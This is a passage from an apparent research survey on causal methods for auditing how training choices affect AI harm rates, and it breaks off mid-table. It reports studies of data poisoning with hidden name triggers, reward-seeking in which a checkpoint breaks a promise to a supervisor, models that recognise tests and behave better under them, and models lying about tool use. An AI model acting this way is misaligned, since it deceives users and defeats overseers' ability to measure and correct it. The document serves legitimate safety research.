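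Li and colleagues describe their work as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. That claim is too strong for an experiment with a small model, two runs per mixture and a single source of toxic text. They also picked the 10% mixture because it gave the lowest toxicity after steering, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. But the experiment shows that comparing base models can give the wrong sign for the effect of filtering on the finished models that people use.

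### Text about AI systems

Tice and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Besides the filtered and unfiltered models, they trained two on unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents. In one set of documents, AI systems facing high-stakes decisions act as their developers intend, and in the other they do not. The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. They generated documents about scenarios similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but not for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

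| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The most tightly controlled comparison is between the last two rows. Both models were trained on the same amount of extra synthetic text about similar situations, and the main difference was how the AI systems in that text behaved. The gap between the models was 42 points on questions with matching documents and 34 points on questions without them, so the models learned more than the answers to particular questions.

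The increase from 45% to 51% is weaker evidence. It did not extend to the second set of questions, and it comes from one model per condition. The study's error bars cover variation across eight prompt wordings but not between training runs. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, so five training runs with different seeds for each of two conditions would take about 200,000 hours.

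Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in conversation and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model trained on aligned documents did so 9% of the time. The model trained on misaligned documents had been the worst of the four before this training, but now did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target, which would fit the toxicity results. In both experiments, the effect of bad pretraining data changed sign after further training.

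### Rewriting one stretch of training

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to change only one stretch of pretraining without retraining the model from the beginning. This requires saved checkpoints, the training data in their original order and the saved state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters.

1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest at some checkpoint.
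2. Search the data used just before that checkpoint for documents that may have caused the behaviour, such as those that mention both France and Paris.
3. Edit or replace those documents, return to the previous checkpoint and repeat the training with the edited data.
4. Compare the new checkpoint with the original on the chosen questions.

Nadkarni and colleagues used this method to study factual knowledge and gender bias. For gender bias, they swapped the pronouns in documents that mention certain professions. Their experiments supported earlier observational findings that models learn facts partly from terms that occur together, but the documents they identified did not fully explain either the knowledge or the bias. They point out that a partial effect still counts as causal, because a feature of the data can cause a behaviour without being its only cause.

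With a developer's cooperation, an auditor could do the same for harm, starting from prompts that a model began to answer harmfully between two checkpoints. Prompts chosen this way would draw fewer harmful answers after any retraining, because of regression to the mean. The auditor can estimate the size of this drop by editing an equal number of unrelated documents in a second run. The method also measures only what one batch of documents adds to a model already trained on everything before it. If the model learned the same thing from earlier documents, editing the later ones may change little.

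### More harmful data, smaller effect

Larger amounts of harmful data don't always have larger effects, but researchers often test one or two amounts and assume that they do. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report counterexamples in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these "poisoned" lists, mixed with "clean" lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction.

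When trained on 30,000 lists in total, the new model never answered Michael in German if the lists were all clean or all poisoned, but it did so 58.7% of the time if 30% were poisoned. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept 5,000 poisoned lists and added 100,000 clean ones, and the rate rose from 0% to 72%. The same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the increase. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the model answered in German at most 4% of the time.

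Their proposed explanation resembles a failure of overlap. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. They suggest that training then tends to link German to the task, and this link has no effect when Michael asks about something else. The clean lists contain the task without the name or German, so the name becomes the better predictor of German.

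Clarke and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned the model on examples of cheating to pass a test, each with an instruction that said passing was the only goal. When the training data contained only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When 20% of the data were these examples and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed near the original model's in both cases, so a test with ordinary prompts would have missed the change.

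An experimenter who compared only 0% and 100% poisoned data would have concluded that the poisoned data were harmless. The effect also changed direction in the toxicity experiments, where steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan text rose to 10% and more toxic beyond that. Researchers therefore need to test several doses, including the realistic one, and should mix the data under study with the kind of data that will accompany them in practice.

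### Small models and substitute treatments

To save money, researchers usually experiment on smaller models than the ones they want to understand. König and colleagues call these proxy models, and the main risk is to external validity, meaning that the results may not hold for the larger model. Predictions from small models can be very accurate. One developer predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But most of these successes are in predicting how well a model predicts text, which improves smoothly with size. Several groups have found that the formulas used for these predictions stop working when the mix of training data changes. An ability that appears only above a certain size can't be studied in smaller models, and this could include the ability to help with a difficult crime.

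Effects can also differ between models of similar size. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmless conversations, using four methods that train only a small number of parameters, and tested 235 variants. Llama's safety was comparatively stable, Qwen's improved slightly, Gemma's fell most and Mistral's varied most, so results from Gemma alone would have been misleading for someone using Qwen. The two methods that learn an artificial prompt also reduced safety more often than the two that adjust the model's internal calculations.

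Researchers can also save money by fine-tuning a finished, full-sized model on the data in question instead of pretraining it again with different data. This threatens construct validity, because the experiment may estimate the effect of a different treatment. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where fine-tuning usually repeats the same private documents several times, while pretraining typically shows each one once and the model soon forgets many of them. Fine-tuning experiments therefore tend to overestimate how much private text a model will reveal.

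For harm, the difference could be larger still. Fine-tuning a finished model on toxic text may undo its refusal training, whereas toxic text in pretraining comes before refusal training and, in the experiments by Li and colleagues, made that training work better. A developer deciding whether to filter pretraining data should not rely on a fine-tuning experiment unless pretraining runs, even small ones, give similar results.

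### Stages of one reinforcement-learning run

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether this teaches models to do what they think the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. They studied four checkpoints from one run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training.

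At each checkpoint, they fine-tuned two copies of the model on invented documents. In the documents for the first copy, the grader preferred one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If R is the share of programs written in the first style, the tendency to follow the grader is:

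Δ = logit R(grader prefers the style) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite)

The logit is the log odds, and a positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. Each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average over 14 coding tests, Δ rose during training for every pair that included the grader and changed comparatively little for the other pairs, such as users against leadership.

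Højmark and colleagues then compared the early and late checkpoints on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
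| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The study makes two comparisons, and the evidence for the first is stronger. Within each checkpoint, the researchers chose the documents, so the gap between 87% and 9% is an effect of what the documents described, though it could depend on details other than the stated preferences. The comparison between checkpoints is observational. It holds the developer, the architecture and the pretraining fixed, which no comparison of different companies' models can do, but it can't separate the effects of the things that changed during the run. For example, late checkpoints may be better at absorbing documents, or may reason for longer and so be more likely to recall them.

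The pairs without the grader provide a check, because if the model had simply become better at absorbing documents in general, those gaps should have increased too. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations and found none that adequately accounted for the rise. A later model might still have become better at recalling facts about graders in particular. The increase was also smaller and less consistent on two of the four main coding tests.

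There was also only one o3 run. The study's intervals cover chance variation in the responses, but not variation between fine-tuning runs or between repetitions of the reinforcement learning. To attribute the change to a particular part of the process, such as the choice of tasks or weaknesses in the grader, a researcher would need parallel runs that differ only in that part.

### Using one run as many experiments

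A single training run involves millions of documents, which a researcher can sometimes treat as separate units in an experiment. This takes much less compute than training more models. Three such designs differ in how they justify comparing treated and untreated units.

The first is difference-in-differences, which Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used to estimate how much better a model predicts a passage because it trained on that passage. They compared each group of training passages with passages kept out of training:

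effect = (change for trained passages) − (change for held-out passages)

Both changes run from just before the model trained on the group to a later checkpoint. If the score rises by 30 for trained passages and 20 for held-out ones (invented figures), the estimated effect is 10. The two groups may start at different levels, but the design assumes parallel trends, meaning that both would have improved by the same amount without training on either. It also assumes no anticipation, meaning that training on a passage has no effect before it happens.

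The researchers applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, using 16,300 passages at 96 points in training. Larger models memorised more and forgot less, and at the end of the first pass through the data, models remembered the most recent passages best. The memorisation pattern in the 410-million-parameter model closely resembled that in the 12-billion-parameter model, so a model about a thirtieth of the size worked well as a proxy. The two smallest models were worse proxies.

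The second design is regression discontinuity, which uses an arbitrary cutoff. Before training, a program called a tokeniser ranks fragments of words and puts the first 32,000, say, into the model's vocabulary. Fragments in the vocabulary are generally more common than those left out, so comparing all of them would be misleading. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, compared fragments just above and just below the cutoff. This assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly there. In models with 850 million parameters, being in the vocabulary made a fragment's characters about 2.7 times as probable. The estimate applies to fragments near the cutoff and may not hold for very common ones.

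The third design randomises. The researcher flips a coin for each of many test items and inserts only the winners into the training data. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, analyse this for attacks that try to tell whether a model trained on a given item. They distinguish three ways of evaluating such an attack:

- Training a separate model for each coin flip is an ordinary randomised trial, but it may take hundreds or thousands of runs.
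- Randomising all the items within one run is a randomised trial with interference, because each item can affect the model's response to the others.
- Using a finished model, with older documents as the trained items and newer ones as the untrained, is an observational study. Topic and style differ between the two groups, so an attack can appear to detect training when it only detects the date.

The coin flips in the second approach remove confounding but not interference. All the items change one shared set of weights, so "untreated" items are untreated only in that the model did not see them directly. To deal with this, Even and colleagues assume that the training procedure is stable, meaning that replacing any one training example changes the model's errors only slightly. König and colleagues note that earlier work on single-run designs gave interference little attention. They assess the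 main research designs as follows.

| Design | Usually sound | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment on a smaller model | Statistical, internal and construct validity | External: the effect may change with size or recipe |
| Substitute treatment or outcome | Statistical, internal and external validity | Construct: the experiment may measure a different effect |
| Comparison of existing models | Construct validity | Internal: confounding and selection. Small samples and varied effects also weaken statistical and external validity |
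| Treated and untreated units within one run | Statistical validity, if there are many units | Internal: interference and differences between the groups. External: the result is only an average over units |
| Inserted items with a baseline calculated from theory | External validity across units | Internal: interference. The other threats depend on the method |

One example of the last design is to insert random noise with known statistical properties into training. The researcher can then calculate from theory what score the noise would have had if it had been left out, and so needs no untreated group. Inserting more items makes the estimate more precise but changes the training recipe being studied. In one experiment, the insertions reduced the model's accuracy by up to 5%.

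### Harm rates and shared weights

Memorisation suits these designs because training on a passage mainly affects how well the model predicts that passage. Changes in harmful behaviour spread more widely. Fraser and colleagues describe earlier research in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated requests. In their own experiments, fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened refusals across a broad set of unsafe requests.

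In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher has 1,000 documents, each with a detailed answer to a different harmful question, and adds a random 500 to the training data. The trained model responds harmfully to 12% of the questions whose documents were added and 9% of the others. Without any of the documents, the rate would have been 5% for both groups. Comparing the two groups within the run gives an effect of 3 percentage points, but adding the documents raised the rate by 7 points on their own questions and 4 points on the rest, or 5.5 points on average. The within-run comparison misses the 4-point increase that both groups share, which may matter most for safety.

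The stability assumption doesn't solve this problem, because it limits only the effect of a single example, and the shared change comes from 500 examples together. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, 5,000 poisoned lists had no effect until the researchers added clean ones, which shows how strong such joint effects can be.

Within-run designs are better suited to harms tied to particular items, such as repeating a person's private details or revealing a fact that appears in only one document. They may also suit hidden triggers. Clarke and colleagues taught one model five triggers at once, each linking a different name to a different language. A researcher could therefore randomly assign different versions of a treatment to different names within one run. However, the examples for one name might serve as contrast for another.

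A developer's filter also provides a cutoff if it removes every document that a classifier scores above, say, 0.8. A researcher could compare the model's answers to questions based on documents just below 0.8 with its answers to questions based on documents just above it. This comparison would show the effect of removing borderline documents, provided that the model could not learn the same material elsewhere. It would show little about the effect of removing the most dangerous documents, whose scores are far from the cutoff.

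If a developer introduced refusal training for one category of harm before the others, the auditor could use difference-in-differences to compare how the harm rates changed between checkpoints. If refusal training on weapons also reduced harmful answers about fraud, the estimate would again omit the shared effect. Parallel trends are harder to defend for harm rates than for memorisation. A category that starts at 2% can't fall by 10 points, so two categories might have parallel trends in log odds but not in percentage points.

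To measure the shared effect, the researcher has to change the total amount of treatment between runs. In the example with 1,000 documents, the researcher would train some small models with none of the documents and others with 500, using several seeds for each. Choosing the 500 at random would show how much of the increase is specific to each document's own question.

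## Carrying an audit's estimate over to deployment

An experiment can show what filtering did to harm rates on the auditor's prompts. A developer or regulator wants to know what filtering will do after release, when people send different requests and the model often runs inside a larger product. Applying the estimate to real use requires further assumptions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that where nobody can justify such assumptions, a benchmark average is not a defensible guarantee about the intended use.

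### Reweighting the test prompts

Let x be the context in which a model responds: the request, the earlier conversation, the developer's instructions and any tools. An auditor can calculate the harm rate in use from test results under three assumptions:

- *Same response behaviour:* in the same context, the model is as likely to respond harmfully in use as in the test.
- *Coverage:* every kind of context that occurs in use also occurs in the test.
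- *Known weights:* the auditor knows how common each kind of context is in use and in the test.

The harm rate in use is then a weighted average of the test results:

h_use = E_test[ w(X) × s(R, X) ], where w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x)

As before, s is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The weight w is above 1 for contexts that are more common in use than in the test. Suppose half the prompts in the 20-model audit were plain requests and half were jailbreaks, and that jailbreaks make up only 5% of real requests. (These figures are invented.)

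| | Share of test | Share of use | Weight | Filtered models | Unfiltered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 50% | 95% | 1.9 | 2% | 4% |
| Jailbreaks | 50% | 5% | 0.1 | 10% | 24% |
| Harm rate in the test | | | | 6% | 14% |
| Harm rate in use | | | | 2.4% | 5.0% |

The gap shrinks from 8 points to 2.6, because filtering helps most against jailbreaks, which are rare in use.

Carrying over the effect of filtering requires a slightly weaker assumption than carrying over the rates, because only the difference between filtered and unfiltered models has to be the same in each context. If something about deployment raised every model's rate by one point, both forecasts would be a point too low, but the 2.6-point gap between them would still be right.

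The formula fails for contexts that the audit never covered. Suppose 10% of real use consists of long sessions with tools, and the audit had none. The weight would be 10% divided by zero, and there are no results to multiply by it. Without further assumptions, the harm rate in those sessions could be anything from 0% to 100% for either group of models, so filtering could change the overall harm rate in real use by anything from a fall of 12.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.7. If the audit barely covered a context, the estimate can depend heavily on a few responses. For example, if 10 of the 1,000 prompts represent half of all use, each has a weight of 50, and a single response moves a model's estimated rate by 5 points.

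In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) study the same problem for medical prediction models that move from one hospital to another. They prove that similar assumptions identify a model's average error at the new hospital, and their formula also corrects for patients with unrecorded outcomes. One assumption is that the same kind of patient has the same risk in both hospitals. It can't be tested directly before deployment, because the new hospital has no recorded outcomes yet. When they broke this assumption in simulations, every method they compared became increasingly biased.

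The weights are uncertain too. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that past conversations alone can't identify the process that generates future ones, since what users write depends on the model's replies and the product's design. Any correction for judge error also has to hold in deployment, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that such a correction can fail on a new model even if the prompts are identical.

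### Scaffolds and answer formats

The assumption that a model responds the same way in an audit and in deployment often fails because testers and users run the model differently. Testers usually send a prompt straight to the model, but many products run it inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, calls tools or has the model check its own work.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on their own and in three scaffolds, scoring 60,112 responses on four benchmarks that covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether models refuse the right requests. Without a scaffold, 75.9% of responses were safe. The rate was 75.1% when the model could work in steps with simple tools and 75.0% when a second copy of the model criticised its first answer. It fell to 68.6% in a "map-reduce" scaffold, where separate calls to the model answer parts of the question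 and a final call combines them. That is 7.3 points lower than without a scaffold (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Some of that fall comes from a change in the question. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the parts rarely received the answer options. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions and five models, four of the models recovered 40% to 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none.

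In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers on four of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the scoring method may account for some of these differences. The format also changed which model scored best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 57% to 42% on multiple-choice questions but lost 60% to 75% on open-ended ones.

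For an audit of training, differences in how models respond to a scaffold matter more than the scaffold's average effect. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Comparing those two models without the scaffold would misstate the gap between them in a map-reduce product by 35.6 points. Gringras did not study training features, but if a feature changes how a model responds to a scaffold, the feature's effect in the product will differ from its effect in the test. Opus 4.6 also helped build the testing software, but the map-reduce result held when that model was excluded, with a fall of 5.6 points.

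The amount of reasoning a model does before answering can also affect its harm rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can pass a test with reasoning on and fail it with reasoning off, and that many deployments shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. Auditors can deal with known differences like these by testing the settings the product will use.

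### Models that recognise a test

A model may also respond to signs that it is in a test, and an auditor can't simply switch those off. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, a term that refers to a model's sensitivity to such signs and does not imply consciousness. If a model recognises a test with probability q, its measured harm rate is:

h_test = q·h_R + (1 − q)·h_N

The harm rate is h_R when the model recognises the test and h_N when it does not. Suppose h_R is 2% and h_N is 12%, and a new stage of training raises q, the share of test cases the model recognises, from 20% to 70% without changing either rate. The measured harm rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the rate in ordinary use stays at 12%, assuming the model never mistakes ordinary use for a test. The audit would therefore overstate the training's benefit in ordinary use by 5 percentage points.

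There is evidence that training changes models' recognition of tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the open Olmo 3 models at successive stages of training. Simple classifiers using the base models' internal activity could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones, and they did better after the models had trained on example answers. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of responses with at least a weak sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.9% to 3.4% at that stage and reached 6.1% in the final reasoning version.

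In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic made them better at telling prompts in a researcher's style from those in an ordinary user's. The improvement was statistically significant for three of four models. The sycophantic models became only slightly more misaligned on other tests, so better recognition need not change behaviour much. But Baek and colleagues also note that misbehaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

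In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) measured how the description of a request affects a model's response. They worded each of 20 items in two ways and gave each wording three introductions, which presented it as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user or as a standalone request. They collected seven responses to each version, for a total of 840 per model. The judge never saw the introductions, so the introductions could not affect the grading directly.

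They tested a base model, OLMo-3-7B, and the instruct version its developer made from it through post-training (all training after pretraining). The table shows how often each complied harmfully.

| | Safety evaluation | Live user | Standalone request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.1% | 20.4% | 19.6% |
| Instruct model | 3.6% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Change after post-training | −22.5 | −13.3 | −13.2 |

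An auditor who presented the requests as a safety evaluation would estimate that post-training reduced harmful compliance by 22.5 points, compared with 13.3 points if the requests appeared to come from live users. In the regression, post-training changed the effect of the evaluation framing on harm (p = 0.025). This result is fragile because there were only 20 items, and one of them produced 29 of the instruct model's 48 harmful responses. A test that resampled whole items gave p = 0.18, although the direction was the same in 99.5% of the resamples.

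Four instruct models from other families moved the opposite way, refusing 7 to 20 points less often under the evaluation framing than under the live-user framing. Most of this contrast between families disappeared when Burnat and Davidson regraded everything with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, though the OLMo instruct model's rate of harmful compliance was still lower under the evaluation framing. They call the study a pilot and make no claim about deception. The phrase "internal safety evaluation" mentions safety as well as testing, so either could have caused the change.

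Telling a model that it is deployed does not reproduce deployment, either. Baek and colleagues found that models still classified 15% to 55% of conversations as evaluations when their instructions said they were deployed. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a model to show a behaviour in tests. A line saying that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the behaviour, but a line saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect.

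An auditor also cannot rely on what models write about being in a test. Heidari and colleagues found that such statements had almost no relationship, prompt by prompt, to the internal signal (correlations below 0.19 in all six models). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real traffic, but cautions that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore also asks models directly to distinguish evaluations from records of deployment.

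### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A more direct approach is to make the test out of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with the GPT-5.4 model and 200,000 with each of three earlier GPT-5 models. The procedure has five steps:

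1. Sample recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, keeping everything before it fixed.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Freeze a grader for each category and use it to measure how often the misbehaviour occurs.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

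The test conversations come from real use, so every weight in the reweighting formula is 1 as long as use does not change. The sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts best describe the remaining traffic.

The replayed conversations were also much harder than traditional tests to recognise as evaluations. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. For replayed conversations, this rate and two other measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, so this check does not show whether a new model would detect that another model had written the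 previous replies.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about the use of tools. Across three releases, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

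Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, selected because they made earlier models misbehave. Among cases that both methods covered and where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where neither model failed on any prompt, so the prompts predicted no direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

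For the main test on GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. They had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best. The table gives five examples, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

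| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have been much closer. The method was better at discovering the behaviour than at predicting its frequency. When the researchers replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, their automated search found it, so OpenAI could have known about it before release.

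Simulations are likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews alongside targeted tests and attempts to break the model.

### Changed conversations and an unrealistic environment

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after release by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations. Write r(X→Y) for the rate when model X continues conversations taken from model Y, and r(X) for X's actual rate in use. Then:

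r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) ] × [ r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4) ]

| Comparison | Held fixed | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| r(5.4→5.2) with r(5.4→5.4) | The model and the simulated environment | The effect of using old conversations instead of new ones |
| r(5.4→5.4) with r(5.4) | The model and the source of the conversations | The effect of simulating the environment |
| r(5.4→5.2) with r(5.4) | The model | The total forecast error |

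The two errors can cancel. If relying on old conversations halves the predicted rate and the simulated environment doubles it, the forecast will match the true rate despite both errors.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast's error. In terms of the reweighting assumptions, the failure was mainly in response behaviour rather than the mix of conversations.

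Each comparison still combines several causes. Old and new conversations can differ in their users, topics and the earlier model's replies. The environment includes both the tools and the software that generates replies. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the live product, and they have since corrected this.

Tool use remains difficult to test because tool results depend on files and websites that change, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions. A GPT-5.4-based judge, shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating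 model had the original session, the matching code, past tool results and read-only network access.

### Why a forecast does not explain a change

The forecast for lying about tools was within 5% of the actual rate, which had more than tripled since GPT-5.2, but it doesn't explain the increase. Comparing r(5.4→5.2) with r(5.2→5.2) holds the conversations and the simulated environment fixed, so it identifies the effect of replacing one model with the other in the simulation. That effect combines every training change OpenAI made between the two releases, so the forecast would be the same whether new data, a different grader or less refusal training had caused the increase.

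Estimating the effect of one change takes a retraining experiment. If X₁ is the version with filtered pretraining data and X₀ the version without, the effect of filtering on conversations from the current model Y is:

r(X₁→Y) − r(X₀→Y)

Errors from the simulated environment cancel if they are the same for both versions, but not if filtering also changes how often the model uses tools that the simulation imitates badly.

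### Public chat data

Outside auditors rarely have a developer's conversation logs, but they can replay public ones. The best-known collection is WildChat, whose makers gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this approach by having three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations.

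The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, which the graders use to detect misaligned actions such as deception. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for those categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate OpenAI post reports that 95% of WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. That accuracy is enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a training effect that halves a rate.

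OpenAI ran these checks using actual rates that outsiders don't have. Outside researchers have mostly used WildChat to study the replies it already contains. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, analysed 100,000 transcripts after excluding immediate refusals and conversations labelled adversarial or explicit. Those exclusions suit a study of everyday failures, but an auditor who replayed the same sample would test almost none of the requests most likely to lead to harm.

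Public data can also become less representative over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in a larger version of WildChat, and used only data from before September 2024 in its main analysis. Williams and colleagues also caution that WildChat may predict the behavior of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models, because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT. They warn against assuming it works for agents that rely heavily on tools.

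## What a safety audit can check and should report

An auditor may report that a model's harm rate is below a certain limit, that the model is safer than its predecessor, or that a change in training made it safer. The last claim needs much more evidence than the other two, and an auditor can check only some of the assumptions behind it.

### What each claim needs

The claim "this model's harm rate is below 1%" describes a single model. To support this claim, an auditor needs prompts drawn from the stated population, enough responses and a judge with known error rates. If the model gives no harmful responses to 1,000 such prompts, its harm rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided the judge missed nothing. The auditor doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model.

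To claim that a new model is safer than the last one, an auditor must also test both with the same prompts, settings and number of attempts, and correct for any difference in the judge's errors between the two. Suppose the old model responds harmfully to 14% of 1,000 prompts and the new one to 6%. The 95% interval for the fall is about 5.4 to 10.6 percentage points, so the new model is almost certainly safer on prompts like these, whatever caused the fall.

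To say that filtering made a model safer is to compare it with a version trained without filtering, but no such version exists. The harm rate could have dropped by the same amount from the old model to the new one if the filter caused all of the drop, if it had no effect, or if it raised the rate while extra refusal training lowered it by more. To attribute the drop to filtering, the auditor needs either an experiment or the assumptions about exchangeability, consistency, overlap and interference.

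The evidence an audit needs therefore depends on who will use it. A customer choosing between two models needs only the comparison, whereas a regulator who wants to make every developer filter its data needs the causal claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* similarly distinguishes explanations and interventions, which require causal identification, from predictions, which generally do not.

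### The assumptions and their checks

In the table, "level" means a claim about one model's harm rate, "comparison" means a claim that one model is safer than another, and "cause" means a claim about the effect of a training feature. "Refute only" means that data can show that the assumption is false but not that it is true.

| Assumption | Claims that need it | Can data test it? | Main check | Access required |
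|---|---|---|---|---|
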